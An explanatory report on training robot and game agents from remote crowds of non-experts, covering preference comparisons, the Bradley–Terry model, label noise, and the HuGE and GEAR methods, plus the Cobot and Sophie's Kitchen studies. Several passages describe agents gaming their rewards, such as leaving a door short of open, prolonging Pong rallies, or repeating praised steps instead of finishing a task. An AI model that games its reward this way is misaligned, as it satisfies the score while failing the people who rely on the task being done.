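# Training AI agents with remote crowds of non-experts

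## What does it mean for a remote crowd to train an agent?

When a remote crowd trains an agent, people who know little about robots take on part of the work that experts usually do. They work from far away and each give only a minute or two. Most robots and game-playing programs learn from a specialist, who writes a formula that scores good behaviour, or from a practised operator, who records the task many times for the machine to copy.

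In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), 109 people compared pictures of a simulated kitchen to help train a robot arm. A volunteer opens a link on a phone, fills in a short form and reads that the arm has to open a sliding cabinet, then a microwave, then a hinged cabinet. A video shows the arm doing all three. Two pictures of the kitchen then appear side by side, and the volunteer taps "left" or "right" for whichever looks closer to the finished task, or "I don't know". The session ends after 30 pairs, or sooner if the volunteer chooses to stop. Sessions took about two minutes on average, or roughly four seconds a pair.

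The volunteer's taps are guidance, which is input that judges or steers the robot's behaviour without performing the task. The volunteer never moves the arm. A person can instead give a demonstration by controlling the arm through a phone, keyboard or virtual-reality headset (teleoperation) and doing the task while the system records it. Anyone who gives either kind of input is a trainer.

### What the agent has to learn

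The arm and the program that controls it form an agent, something that observes its surroundings and chooses actions step by step. The state is the agent's situation at one moment. In the kitchen, it consists of the position and rotation of the robot's hand and how far each door is open. An action is a single choice, here one of 27 small moves of the hand, plus settings for its rotation and grip. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training the agent means adjusting the network's numbers until the policy works.

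Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and shifts its policy toward the actions that brought more reward in total. Many games already provide a reward in the form of points, but for a task in a kitchen, somebody has to supply it. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), defining a valid reward for many real-world problems is as hard as solving the problem itself.

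The easiest reward to write is 1 when all three doors are open and 0 otherwise, but it is nearly useless to an untrained agent. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) point out in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* that rewards of this kind are almost always zero, and a long string of zeros doesn't show the agent which actions to repeat. An untrained agent moves at random. If a task needed ten particular moves in a row, each one of 27, random play would produce the sequence about once in 200 trillion attempts. Real tasks are easier because many different paths open a door, but the chance of success still falls with every added step. Some researchers give the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. That helps, but on a simulated floor of nine rooms, Torne and colleagues show such an agent finding the target room only after wandering through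 all the others.

An expert can write a reward with more hints in it. The one for the kitchen amounts to this:

reward = − (distance from the arm to the current door) − (how far that door is from its target position) − bonus × (number of doors still waiting after it)

Without the last term, the reward would drop as soon as the slider opened, because the formula would switch to the microwave, which is farther from the hand. The agent could then earn more reward by leaving the slider slightly short of fully open. Mistakes like this are easy to make, and an expert typically finds them by watching what the agent does and rewriting the reward. MIT's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* describes this cycle as slow and hard to scale up. Even with the bonus term, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on hand-written rewards of this sort performed very poorly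 on most of the six test tasks in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*. The paper attributes this to not having tuned the rewards.

An agent can also earn its reward exactly as written without doing what anybody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple reward built from the robot's sensor readings will often have this result. People notice the problem at a glance. In a small study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short animations of a robot, each with its total reward printed above it. For some pairs, most of them chose the lower-scoring animation because the higher-scoring motion looked clumsy or indirect.

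Imitation learning needs no reward. A person performs the task, the system stores each state and the action the person took, and the policy learns to predict the action from the state. This requires someone who can do the task, but Christiano and colleagues note that people can often recognise behaviour they could not demonstrate, for instance in a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one.

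### What a trainer can contribute

Comparing two pictures is one of several ways to guide an agent. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier idea that whatever the trainer does counts as a choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two states or clips, and a demonstration is a choice of one course of action from everything the robot could have done. The larger the set, the more a single choice can reveal. Choosing between two options yields at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and choosing among ten yields at most 3.3 bits.

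The timings in the table below come from different tasks, so only the large gaps mean much. The comparison times come from the kitchen volunteers and from the contractors who judged one- to two-second clips for Christiano and colleagues. The times for suggested actions come from *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026), in which trainers dragged a 3D image of a robot arm to where it should go next. The demonstration times are averages for four input devices, measured in *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) on simulated tasks such as assembling parts and tidying away a mug.

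| Input | What the trainer does | Time and equipment | Information it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two states or clips | Often 3–5 seconds; a phone or web browser | At most one bit |
| Right/wrong signal | Approves or rejects an action or an attempt | A keypress each time, plus the time spent watching; any device with buttons | At most one bit per judgement |
| Running rating | Scores the behaviour as it unfolds, for example from 1 to 10 | Attention for as long as the agent acts; a screen and a slider or keys | At most 3.3 bits per rating on a ten-point scale |
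| Suggested goal or action | Shows where the agent should go next | 7–12 seconds (range of task medians); a web browser | For a robot hand, a position, an orientation and open or closed grip, for one state |
| Full demonstration | Performs the whole task by remote control | About 26 seconds with a headset, 30 with a phone, 46 with a keyboard; practice helps | Some 600 successive commands in 30 seconds, along one path |

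The figures in the last column are upper limits. A comparison that everybody would answer the same way teaches almost nothing, and the 600 commands (20 a second for 30 seconds) largely repeat one another because the hand moves so little in a twentieth of a second. Coverage also matters, because a demonstration describes only the states along one path, whereas a comparison can concern any two states the agent has reached, including odd ones that no competent person would reach.

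Comparisons are not always quick. When 25 people designed signals for a robot in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), each query took them 27 seconds on average, about as long as a phone demonstration in *COBALT*. The time a comparison takes depends largely on what the trainer has to look at. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that the clips are significantly more useful to the agent.

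The effort of giving feedback is separate from the time it takes. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared 12 people who answered preference questions with an earlier group of 12 who corrected a robot by guiding its arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, the average score for physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for hand-guiding. Hand-guiding happens beside the robot, though, so the gap may be much smaller for someone demonstrating from home with a phone.

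### From comparisons to scores

Thirty taps on "left" or "right" do not yet tell an agent how good any one state is. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns comparisons into scores. Give state A the score a and state B the score b. The probability that a trainer prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose that in A the slider is open, and in B every door is shut. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so about 73 trainers in 100 should pick A. A gap of 3 raises this to 95 in 100, and equal scores give an even split. Only the difference between the scores counts, and a larger difference means a more reliable choice, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Scores of 102 and 101 would therefore give the same result as 2 and 1. In chess, the gap between two players'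 ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate unknown scores from known answers. If 73 of 100 trainers prefer A, the gap that fits best is ln(73/27), or about 1. In practice most pairs get only one or two answers, and a neural network computes the score from the state, so each answer also shifts the scores of similar states that nobody has compared. Each answer adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network had assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the trainer picks A and 1.31 if the trainer picks B. Surprising answers therefore change the scores more, which is a problem when the trainer picked the wrong option by accident.

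Researchers soften this in two ways. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the question. The predicted probability then never rises above 95%. When the scores differ by 10, the network's penalty for a wrong answer is about 3 instead of 10. The other adjustment multiplies both scores by a "rationality" factor, β. At β = 0 the trainer chooses at random, and as β grows the trainer approaches perfect consistency. When the scores differ by 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of picking the better state from 73% to 62%.

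Some systems score states by their distance from the goal, so that lower is better. The formula then takes a minus sign in front of each score, as it does in the version that Balsells and colleagues use. (*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* prints it without the minus sign, though the accompanying text requires one.)

The model is a simplification, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences never run in a circle, a single number captures them, only the gap between scores matters, and who is answering makes no difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that circles do occur when different features decide different comparisons. For a crowd, though, the assumption about who is answering is probably the most troublesome. Suppose half the trainers judge the kitchen by how many doors are open and the other half by how near the hand is to the next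 handle. When the two standards conflict, the votes split evenly and the states get equal scores, just as they would if everyone had guessed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that no finite set of two-way comparisons can identify such hidden groups; identifying them requires rankings of three or more options.

How much this matters depends on the question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), discussing ratings of chatbot answers, describes preference labels as judgements made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure. Two reasonable people may disagree. Robot tasks tend to leave less room for disagreement, because a microwave door is either open or it isn't. People can still reasonably disagree, mostly about half-finished states, and an agent in training spends most of its time in those states.

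### Who is in the crowd

In this report, a non-expert is a trainer with no special knowledge of robotics, machine learning or the task. Studies use the word more loosely. Of the 47 people who suggested actions for Song and colleagues, 43 were university students. Thirty-seven had never used a robot arm, but 22 had at least some experience of robotics. Of the 109 kitchen volunteers, 43 reported a graduate or professional degree. These backgrounds don't make them experts, but neither group is representative of the public.

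Non-experts also become more expert with practice. Agarwal and colleagues remark that earlier demonstration projects relied on a handful of users, who had time to become nearly expert, whereas their own project used 50-odd inexperienced operators in nine countries. The contractors in the 2017 preference study began with a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs, so they can hardly have been novices by the end.

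"Remote" means that the trainer interacts with the agent only through a screen. The trainer cannot walk around the robot to see what the cabinet door is hiding, or nudge the arm by hand. The researchers cannot see whether the trainer is paying attention, and an answer may come late or never. If no answer came within 30 seconds, the kitchen system dropped the questions and went on training. Input that may arrive at any time while the agent keeps learning is called asynchronous feedback.

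In a crowd, each member contributes little, and the project cannot count on any of them coming back. The kitchen volunteers supplied 2,678 labels (recorded answers), about 25 each. When Balsells and colleagues had a crowd guide a real wheeled robot through a living room, 40 people gave 453 comparisons over eight hours, or about 11 each. Eleven comparisons are barely enough to tell whether someone is careful, though a thousand would be.

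The people behind these numbers had different reasons to take part. The kitchen volunteers were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, so they had nothing to gain from cheating and may have wanted to help. The living-room trainers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay and can sometimes earn more by answering faster. Employed teleoperators, who control robots for a living, practise daily and can be retrained by a supervisor, but their employer pays for whole shifts. Error rates are likely to be lower among acquaintances than in a marketplace, and the speed of employed operators doesn't show how fast a first-time user would be.

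In the paper, the 109 volunteers judged pictures of the simulated kitchen, and a single annotator supplied the labels for each real-robot experiment. MIT's news article instead links the volunteers to the tests in which real robot arms drew a letter and moved objects.

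## How can an agent learn from answers that are often wrong?

An agent can cope with many wrong answers if the answers influence only where it explores, and it uses its own recorded attempts to learn how to move. Torne and colleagues took this approach in their kitchen experiment to avoid the weaknesses of an older design, in which the answers define the reward.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

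In the older design, which Christiano and colleagues scaled up to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts and adjusts its policy to maximise predicted reward. The second sends a trainer pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour. The third uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a neural network, the reward model, to all the trainer's answers so far. The reward model scores every step the agent takes, so people need to judge less than 1% of its behaviour. With 700 answers, the agent did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as it did with the true reward.

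A reward model can mislead an agent even when every answer is right. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, from a program that never made mistakes, the model captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevents this, because trainers see the odd behaviour and vote against it.

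Human answers were also less useful than perfect ones. On most of the Atari games, an agent trained on people's answers often did about as well as one trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated their answers on a few kinds of situation.

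### How mistakes create false peaks

Wrong answers can trap an agent by raising the predicted reward in the wrong place. Suppose the predicted reward is 0 at the start, 3 at the goal, and 1 in an alcove off the route. A trainer who misjudges a picture of the alcove may raise its predicted reward to 2.5. An agent that enters the alcove then stays there, because every small step out lowers its reward. If it had already visited the goal, it could compare 3 with 2.5 and leave, but an agent in training usually hasn't been there yet.

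With enough answers per pair, random mistakes cancel out. If 30% of answers are wrong, the other 70% still put the states in the right order. But most pairs get only one or two answers, which is too few. The agent makes this worse by seeking high scores, which leads it to states that wrong answers have overrated. When Torne and colleagues added heavy noise to the answers in a simulated four-room floor, the learned scores had three peaks, and only one was at the goal.

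Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, cite an earlier benchmark in which learning was substantially impaired when just 10% of answers were wrong. When they flipped 40% of the answers at random in their own test on a simulated button-pressing task, PEBBLE, a widely used refinement of the 2017 design, failed completely.

Real answers can be wrong even more often. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examines two existing sets of human comparisons, in which people judged a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. Their answers contradicted the programmed reward in 60% and 55% of cases. Random answers would contradict it only half the time, so these people were probably judging by something the reward left out, such as how natural the motion looked. If so, some of the answers were wrong only by the standard of that reward, but they would still mislead an agent that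 has to satisfy it.

### Removing the wrong answers

One remedy is to keep the reward model and try to filter the wrong answers out of its training data. An answer that differs sharply from the model's prediction produces a high loss, so a high loss may indicate a mistake. A single model that filters its own data can reinforce its own errors, because it keeps the answers that match its predictions. Huang and colleagues therefore train three reward models in a ring. Each model selects the 60% of answers in a batch with the lowest loss, and the next model trains only on those.

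On a simulated hammering task with 40% of answers flipped, this raised the share of correct answers in the training data from 60% to about 80%. On the button-pressing task, the ring raised the success rate from zero to about 40%, and adding one expert demonstration raised it to about 90%. PEBBLE with the same demonstration did poorly, though it didn't fail completely, so the 90% result depended on both the ring and the demonstration. A project that relies on non-experts would still need a source for that demonstration.

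*Residual Reward Models* instead starts with a rough reward that somebody supplies in advance and uses the answers only to correct it. When a scripted trainer gave fewer answers than usual, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while most versions with a rough starting reward stayed at 85% or above. They also still performed well when 10% of the answers were wrong. According to the paper, severe errors still do harm because the agent needs accurate answers to correct a flawed starting reward.

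A filter works best when mistakes are random, but trainers are more likely to err when two clips look alike or when something hides an important detail. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) programmed a trainer to err in particular cases and tested RIME, a leading filter for random errors. The table gives the average final score of a simulated running robot, where higher is better.

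| Where the wrong answers fall | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Mostly on pairs with similar motion | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| On pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| On pairs that combine both features | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

In these tests, errors on pairs that the reward model can't separate do the most damage, probably because it had the most to learn from those answers. But scores varied a lot between runs, and the pattern depends on the task. For a simulated walker with 40% wrong answers, errors on similar motions did less harm than random ones (scores of 360 against 120). Across the three robots, the patterned errors were harder to handle than random ones in 83% of comparisons at the 10% level. Methods without a filter often beat RIME.

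Some wrong answers hardly affect how well an agent learns. Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to train an agent to balance a pole on a cart. The model chose wrongly 46% of the time, mostly between pictures that looked nearly the same. The agent still learned, but it failed outright when the same share of errors was random. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will learn.

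### Letting the answers choose where to explore

Torne and colleagues point out that a reward does two jobs: it defines the best behaviour, and it leads the agent there. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses people's answers only to lead the agent. It repeats the following cycle:

1. **Choose a target.** A network called the goal selector learns from the comparisons how far each state is from the goal. HuGE draws one of the states the agent has already visited, favouring those that seem close. Torne and colleagues call this state a breadcrumb.
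2. **Return to it.** The agent starts from its usual position and uses its current policy to head for the breadcrumb. It stops when it arrives, runs out of time or gets stuck.
3. **Explore from there.** The agent takes random actions for a set number of steps, which may carry it somewhere new.
4. **Learn from the attempt.** The policy trains on what the agent did, by hindsight relabelling.
5. **Update the goal selector.** If new comparisons have come in, the goal selector trains on them. If not, the cycle continues without them.

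Hindsight relabelling treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. Suppose the arm heads for the microwave and ends up with its hand on the sliding cabinet. As an attempt at the microwave, this is a failure. As a record of how to reach the slider, it is a success, and the policy can imitate it. Each action also counts as a step toward every state that came after it, so an attempt with three actions gives six examples:

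- from the first action: how to reach the second, third and fourth states;
- from the second action: how to reach the third and fourth states;
- from the third action: how to reach the fourth state.

A 100-step attempt in the kitchen gives up to 5,050 examples. The policy learns to imitate them as it would a person's demonstrations, but with the goal as an extra input. This step doesn't use the trainers' comparisons, so a trainer's mistake can't make the wrong place the goal.

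Relabelling without guidance often fails because the agent only learns to reach places it has already been. Torne and colleagues show an agent trained this way that never found the target room on the simulated floor of nine rooms. It had practised reaching nearby spots, and when told to go to a room behind a wall, it headed straight into the wall.

### How far to trust the goal selector

HuGE draws its breadcrumb with this formula, where d is the estimated distance from a state to the goal:

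chance of picking a state = exp(−α × d) / (sum of exp(−α × d) over all visited states)

A smaller d means a shorter distance, as in the version by Balsells and colleagues. The number α sets how strongly the agent relies on the estimates. At α = 0, it ignores them and picks every visited state equally often.

In the simulated Four Rooms task, the agent starts in the bottom right room and has to reach the top right room. A wall separates the two, so the only route runs through both rooms on the left. In this example, the agent has visited three places so far, and each is assigned a distance: 1 for the doorway on the left, 2 for the middle of the first room, and 4 for a spot against the wall just below the goal. With α = 1, the weights are exp(−1) = 0.368, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−4) = 0.018, so the agent picks the doorway 71% of the time, the middle of the room 26% and the wall 3.5%.

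Now suppose the trainers judge by straight-line distance and overlook the wall. The spot below the goal looks best and the doorway looks worst, so the estimates for these two spots swap. 71% of the agent's picks are a dead end, but it still tries the doorway about once in 28 picks. It does find the way out, though this takes roughly 20 times as long as with correct estimates. Once it gets through the doorway, it can practise that route and explore beyond it.

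A larger α speeds up learning when the estimates are right but slows it down badly when they are wrong. At α = 2, the agent goes to the doorway in 88% of picks when the estimates are correct, but only about once in 460 picks after the swap. At α = 3, it goes there in 95% of picks when they are correct and about once in 8,500 after the swap. With one 50-step attempt per pick, 8,500 picks take 425,000 steps, which is feasible in a simulator but probably not on a real robot.

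A very small α also causes a problem, because the agent soon has thousands of visited states to choose from. If one state lies at distance 1 and a thousand old ones lie at distance 4, the agent picks the promising state only 2% of the time with α = 1, but 89% of the time with α = 3. The best setting depends on how many states the agent has stored and how good the answers are, and developers can't know the quality of the answers in advance.

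Random mistakes are partly self-correcting. At α = 1, the formula for picking a state has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, so if 70% of trainers say that A is closer than B, a well-fitted goal selector makes the agent pick A 70 times for every 30 times it picks B. As answers get noisier, the estimated distances get closer to each other and the agent explores more evenly. Mistakes that most trainers share, such as overlooking the wall, instead make the goal selector strongly favor the wrong states, and the agent can then recover only through an occasional unlikely pick.

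### Robots that nobody resets

HuGE requires the agent to return to its starting position before each attempt. This is easy in a simulator, but in a living room somebody has to carry the robot back. Balsells and colleagues removed this requirement in Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning (GEAR). The robot alternates between heading for the goal and heading back to its starting position. The same policy controls both trips because it takes the destination as an input.

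Without resets, a state close to the goal can still be a bad subgoal (a state to aim for on the way) because the robot can't reach it from its current state. GEAR therefore adds a density model, which estimates how often the training data contain a given pair of current state and later state. If the robot has often gone from one state to another, the policy has had plenty of examples to imitate and can probably do it again. GEAR discards every candidate subgoal whose density falls below a threshold and draws from the rest according to their estimated distance to the goal. If none remain, the robot explores at random.

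If the distances are again 1, 2 and 4, and the robot has never travelled from its present position to the closest state, GEAR drops that state and picks the closer of the other two 88% of the time and the farther 12%. It also chooses a target again at short intervals, every five steps in one comparison, whereas HuGE keeps one target for a whole attempt.

The threshold needs tuning. Balsells and colleagues tried values of 1, 5, 10 and 20 on a navigation task, and 5 worked best. They also warn that density is a valid stand-in for reachability only in a small set of systems, where motion is slow and momentum hardly matters. The assumption holds for a puck that stays where the robot leaves it, but not for a ball that keeps rolling.

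### Results in simulation

The labels in all the tests below were synthetic. A program compared two states using a hand-written reward or distance and reported which was better. These tests can show whether the algorithms work when the quality of the answers is known, but not what kinds of mistakes people make.

Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with other methods on six simulated tasks. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over four runs, so lower is better. Each row has its own scale. In the "Direct choice" column, the trainer picks the state to aim for and the system doesn't learn a goal selector.

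| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from comparisons | Relabelling alone | Direct choice | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 29.6 | 8.54 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck past walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 11.72 | 11.28 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.87 | 12.63 | 12.75 |

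HuGE's advantage was largest on tasks with several stages, where an agent must finish one part before starting the next. HuGE also roughly matched a version with perfect distance estimates. On the maze, however, an agent with a hand-written reward did better. When the task is mainly to get from one place to another, an expert can write a good reward in a line or two, so a crowd's feedback helps less.

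Some of the gap between HuGE and the method that learns a reward may come from differences in their learning algorithms and network sizes, as well as from how they use the labels. HuGE's policy network was considerably larger.

Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR on four simulated tasks without resets: pushing a puck, driving a wheeled robot around furniture, opening and closing a microwave, and moving through four rooms. They report that GEAR learned all four and outperformed every alternative, including a learned reward, a hand-written reward, relabelling alone and HuGE. HuGE often chose targets it couldn't reach and got trapped. In the pushing task, GEAR's agent reached far more of its chosen subgoals. HuGE was never meant to run without resets, so the comparison with HuGE mainly confirms that the density model works.

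#### Adding noise to the labels

Torne and colleagues tested the effect of noise in Four Rooms, where the start is about 1.6 units from the goal. They added random error to the distances that the synthetic trainer compared. The agent needed more steps to succeed as the noise increased, but it still succeeded even at a noise level of 1.

If that noise level means a separate random error with a standard deviation of 1 on each distance, the trainer gets 36% of answers wrong when two states are half a unit apart, which is about one room. The error rate falls to 13% when the states are as far apart as the start and the goal, and approaches 50% for states at nearly equal distances. This is a lot of noise, but of a fairly mild kind, because the errors are independent and become rarer as the difference grows. The test didn't include a trainer who consistently overlooks the wall, or a reward-maximising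 agent learning from the same noisy labels. Torne and colleagues infer from the three peaks that such an agent would get stuck.

They also tried withholding information. In one test, the synthetic trainer answered only when the two states differed in distance by more than a set amount. In another, they stopped training the goal selector once the agent reached one of the earlier rooms. The agent succeeded in both cases, but more slowly. The goal selector had learned a general direction that carried over to rooms it had no answers about, and the agent found the rest of the way by exploring randomly.

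#### Saving labels

Learning a goal selector also reduces the number of labels needed. Torne and colleagues report that it takes 50% fewer labels on average than direct choice. When a person picks one target state, that answer helps only until the agent reaches it. A goal selector generalises from each answer to similar states, so it can suggest the next target without another label.

The 50% saving comes from Four Rooms alone and varies with the number of attempts between questions. The saving was 40% with questions every 15 or 100 attempts, and 59% with questions every 500. With questions every 500 attempts, three of the four direct-choice runs never succeeded, so the 59% is based on only one successful direct-choice run. With questions every 100 attempts, two of the four failed. These failures may be better evidence for the goal selector than the percentages.

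#### Starting from five demonstrations

A few demonstrations can give HuGE a head start. The policy first learns to imitate them. The goal selector can learn from them too, on the assumption that later states are closer to the goal than earlier ones. A 100-step demonstration then supplies about 5,000 comparisons without anyone having to answer a question, nearly twice as many as the 109 kitchen volunteers gave. But these comparisons all come from one path, and the assumption fails wherever the person backtracks.

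HuGE needed far fewer steps to succeed when it started with five demonstrations, and it beat imitation alone. On block stacking, imitation alone finished an average of 1.91 from the goal, compared with 0.01 for HuGE. On the castle, the distance fell from 4.21 to 1.87. HuGE without demonstrations had reached 0.36 on the castle, so demonstrations save time but don't always lead to a better final policy.

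### Does the policy stay unbiased?

Torne and colleagues describe HuGE's policies as "unbiased". They say that wrong or missing feedback hinders exploration, but the policy still converges to the optimal solution. The policy isn't trained on the labels, but the labels determine where the agent goes, and the policy imitates what the agent did there. Bad answers can therefore still affect the policy through the data.

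Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show how this happens. Imitating relabelled attempts amounts to pooling all the actions the agent has taken in a state, whatever it was trying to reach, and then weighting each action by how often it leads to the goal in question:

new share of an action ∝ (its share in the pooled data) × (its chance of leading to the goal)

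The weighting improves the policy. The pooling can make it worse, sometimes by more than the weighting gains.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. The left passage leads to the goal 30% of the time and the right passage 40%, perhaps because the wheels slip. The best policy is therefore to always go right. If the pooled data contain both choices equally often, the imitating policy goes right only 57% of the time and succeeds in 36% of attempts. If mistaken answers send the robot toward targets on the left, so that 90% of the pooled choices are "left", the policy goes right 13% of the time and succeeds in 31% of attempts. More data won't help, since the proportions stay the same.

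In a small test with three actions and three goals, Eysenbach and colleagues found that repeated rounds of imitation made the policies for two of the goals worse than they were at the start. In a simple navigation task, they told the agent to seek one goal nine times as often as another, and it never learned a good route to the rarer one. On a standard set of harder goal-reaching tasks, correcting the problem improved results by a median of only 3%, but the improvement was 149% when they skewed the actions and 62% when they skewed the goals.

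These results matter for HuGE because its goal selector deliberately skews the targets. When the answers are good, the skew favours the route to the goal and probably does little harm. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that repeated imitation reaches the best policy if the agent pursues only one goal and learns perfectly from each round. HuGE comes closer to this case late in training, when most of its targets lie near the goal. The risk is greatest when many trainers make the same mistake, because the data then keep filling up with attempts to reach the wrong place.

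The correction uses a second network to learn how often the agent takes each action regardless of the goal, then divides by that share. In the junction example, each round then multiplies the odds of going right by 4/3, no matter how uneven the data are. A policy that starts at even odds goes right about 95% of the time after ten rounds. HuGE could adopt this correction by adding one more network.

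Chance is a large part of the problem, because an agent can mistake a lucky success for a good choice only when the same action in the same state can have different results. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) disproved convergence to the best policy for a wide class of environments that involve chance. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proved that methods of this family converge to optimal policies when there is no chance, and under certain conditions come close when there is only a little. These proofs cover environments with a finite number of states and leave out the errors that come from neural networks and limited data.

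The proofs also assume that the policy is given the number of steps it has left. Torne and colleagues' policy receives the goal but not this number, so it may imitate detours as readily as direct routes. Their tests might not reveal this, because an attempt counts as a success if the agent is at the goal when time runs out, however it got there. In a simulator, where the same push usually has the same effect, wrong answers are therefore likely to slow the agent and perhaps make it somewhat less efficient. On a real robot, where wheels slip and objects shift in the gripper, they could also lower the finished policy's success rate.

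## What have remote crowds taught agents so far?

Ordinary people working online have taught agents which conversational moves people like in a chat room, how to open three doors in a simulated kitchen, how to cross a living room and how to push a bowl across a table. These tasks are all fairly simple, and there are few studies. In those with real robots, nobody measured how much the crowd's answers added.

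### Tastes in a chat room

In May 2000, a program called Cobot began learning from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-only online world. Users moved between rooms, talked, and typed verbs such as "hug" to act things out. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions. It could keep quiet, change the subject in one of four ways, start one of two kinds of "roll call", comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. A roll call was a local word game in which somebody announced a complaint, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who agreed joined in.

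In *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, anyone could respond to the agent's actions by typing "reward" or "punish". Friendly and hostile verbs also counted as weaker versions of the same signals. Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and collected 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, so at most about one action in 20 drew a response. A few people did most of the training. While 218 users gave 20 responses or fewer, 15 gave 50 or more, and one, "User M", gave 594. If the program had pooled all the responses into a single reward, User M would have supplied nearly a fifth of them.

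Isbell and colleagues had expected this, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. For User M, it learned to start a roll call 99% of the time. For User S, it learned to comment on the mood of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had chosen at random. Cobot shifted strongly toward roll calls when User M entered the Living Room and returned to a more even mix when User M left. Some preferences depended on the situation. User O, for example, seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

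For most other users, the learned policy stayed close to random because they had given too little feedback or their feedback showed no steady preference. The average was about 12 responses per person, which is few for ranking nine actions, and the program credited some of them to the wrong action. Cobot also replied when users spoke to it, and if a user rewarded one of these replies, the program credited the reward to Cobot's last unprompted action.

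The kitchen volunteers each gave only about twice as many answers, but Torne and colleagues could pool those answers because everybody was judging the same thing, how close a picture was to a finished task. People's tastes in small talk can't be pooled this way.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that an agent is getting worse. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. Users got bored with things they had enjoyed at first, and they stopped rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they wanted. Users M and S gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. Having people compare two pictures avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't depend on them giving feedback whenever they are pleased.

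The experiment shows that an agent can learn the preferences of a few persistent trainers in a busy public place. Isbell and colleagues checked whether the learned policies matched the rewards, which doesn't establish that people enjoyed the room more as a result. They consider it virtually impossible to repeat an experiment in a community like this one.

### Teaching a character to bake

In *Sophie's Kitchen*, a computer game from the MIT Media Lab, the player teaches a virtual character called Sophie to bake a cake. The player can't control Sophie, but can use a slider to send her a reward between −1 and 1. Starting in 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal used the game to study how people teach. The first 18 players came to the lab, so they were not a remote crowd. All but one taught Sophie the task, though some took much longer than others.

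Players also used the slider to encourage what they hoped the agent would do next, but a standard reinforcement learning algorithm applies each reward to what the agent has just done. Suppose Sophie turns toward a bowl and the player moves the slider up, meaning "yes, pick that up". The algorithm rewards the turn, so Sophie may learn to face the bowl without becoming more likely to pick it up.

Players also gave more positive rewards than negative ones. If every small step earns praise, an agent that maximises its total reward may collect more by repeating a praised step than by finishing the cake. The meaning of a reward can also change during a session. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal observed in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people adjusted how they taught as they worked out how the learner behaved.

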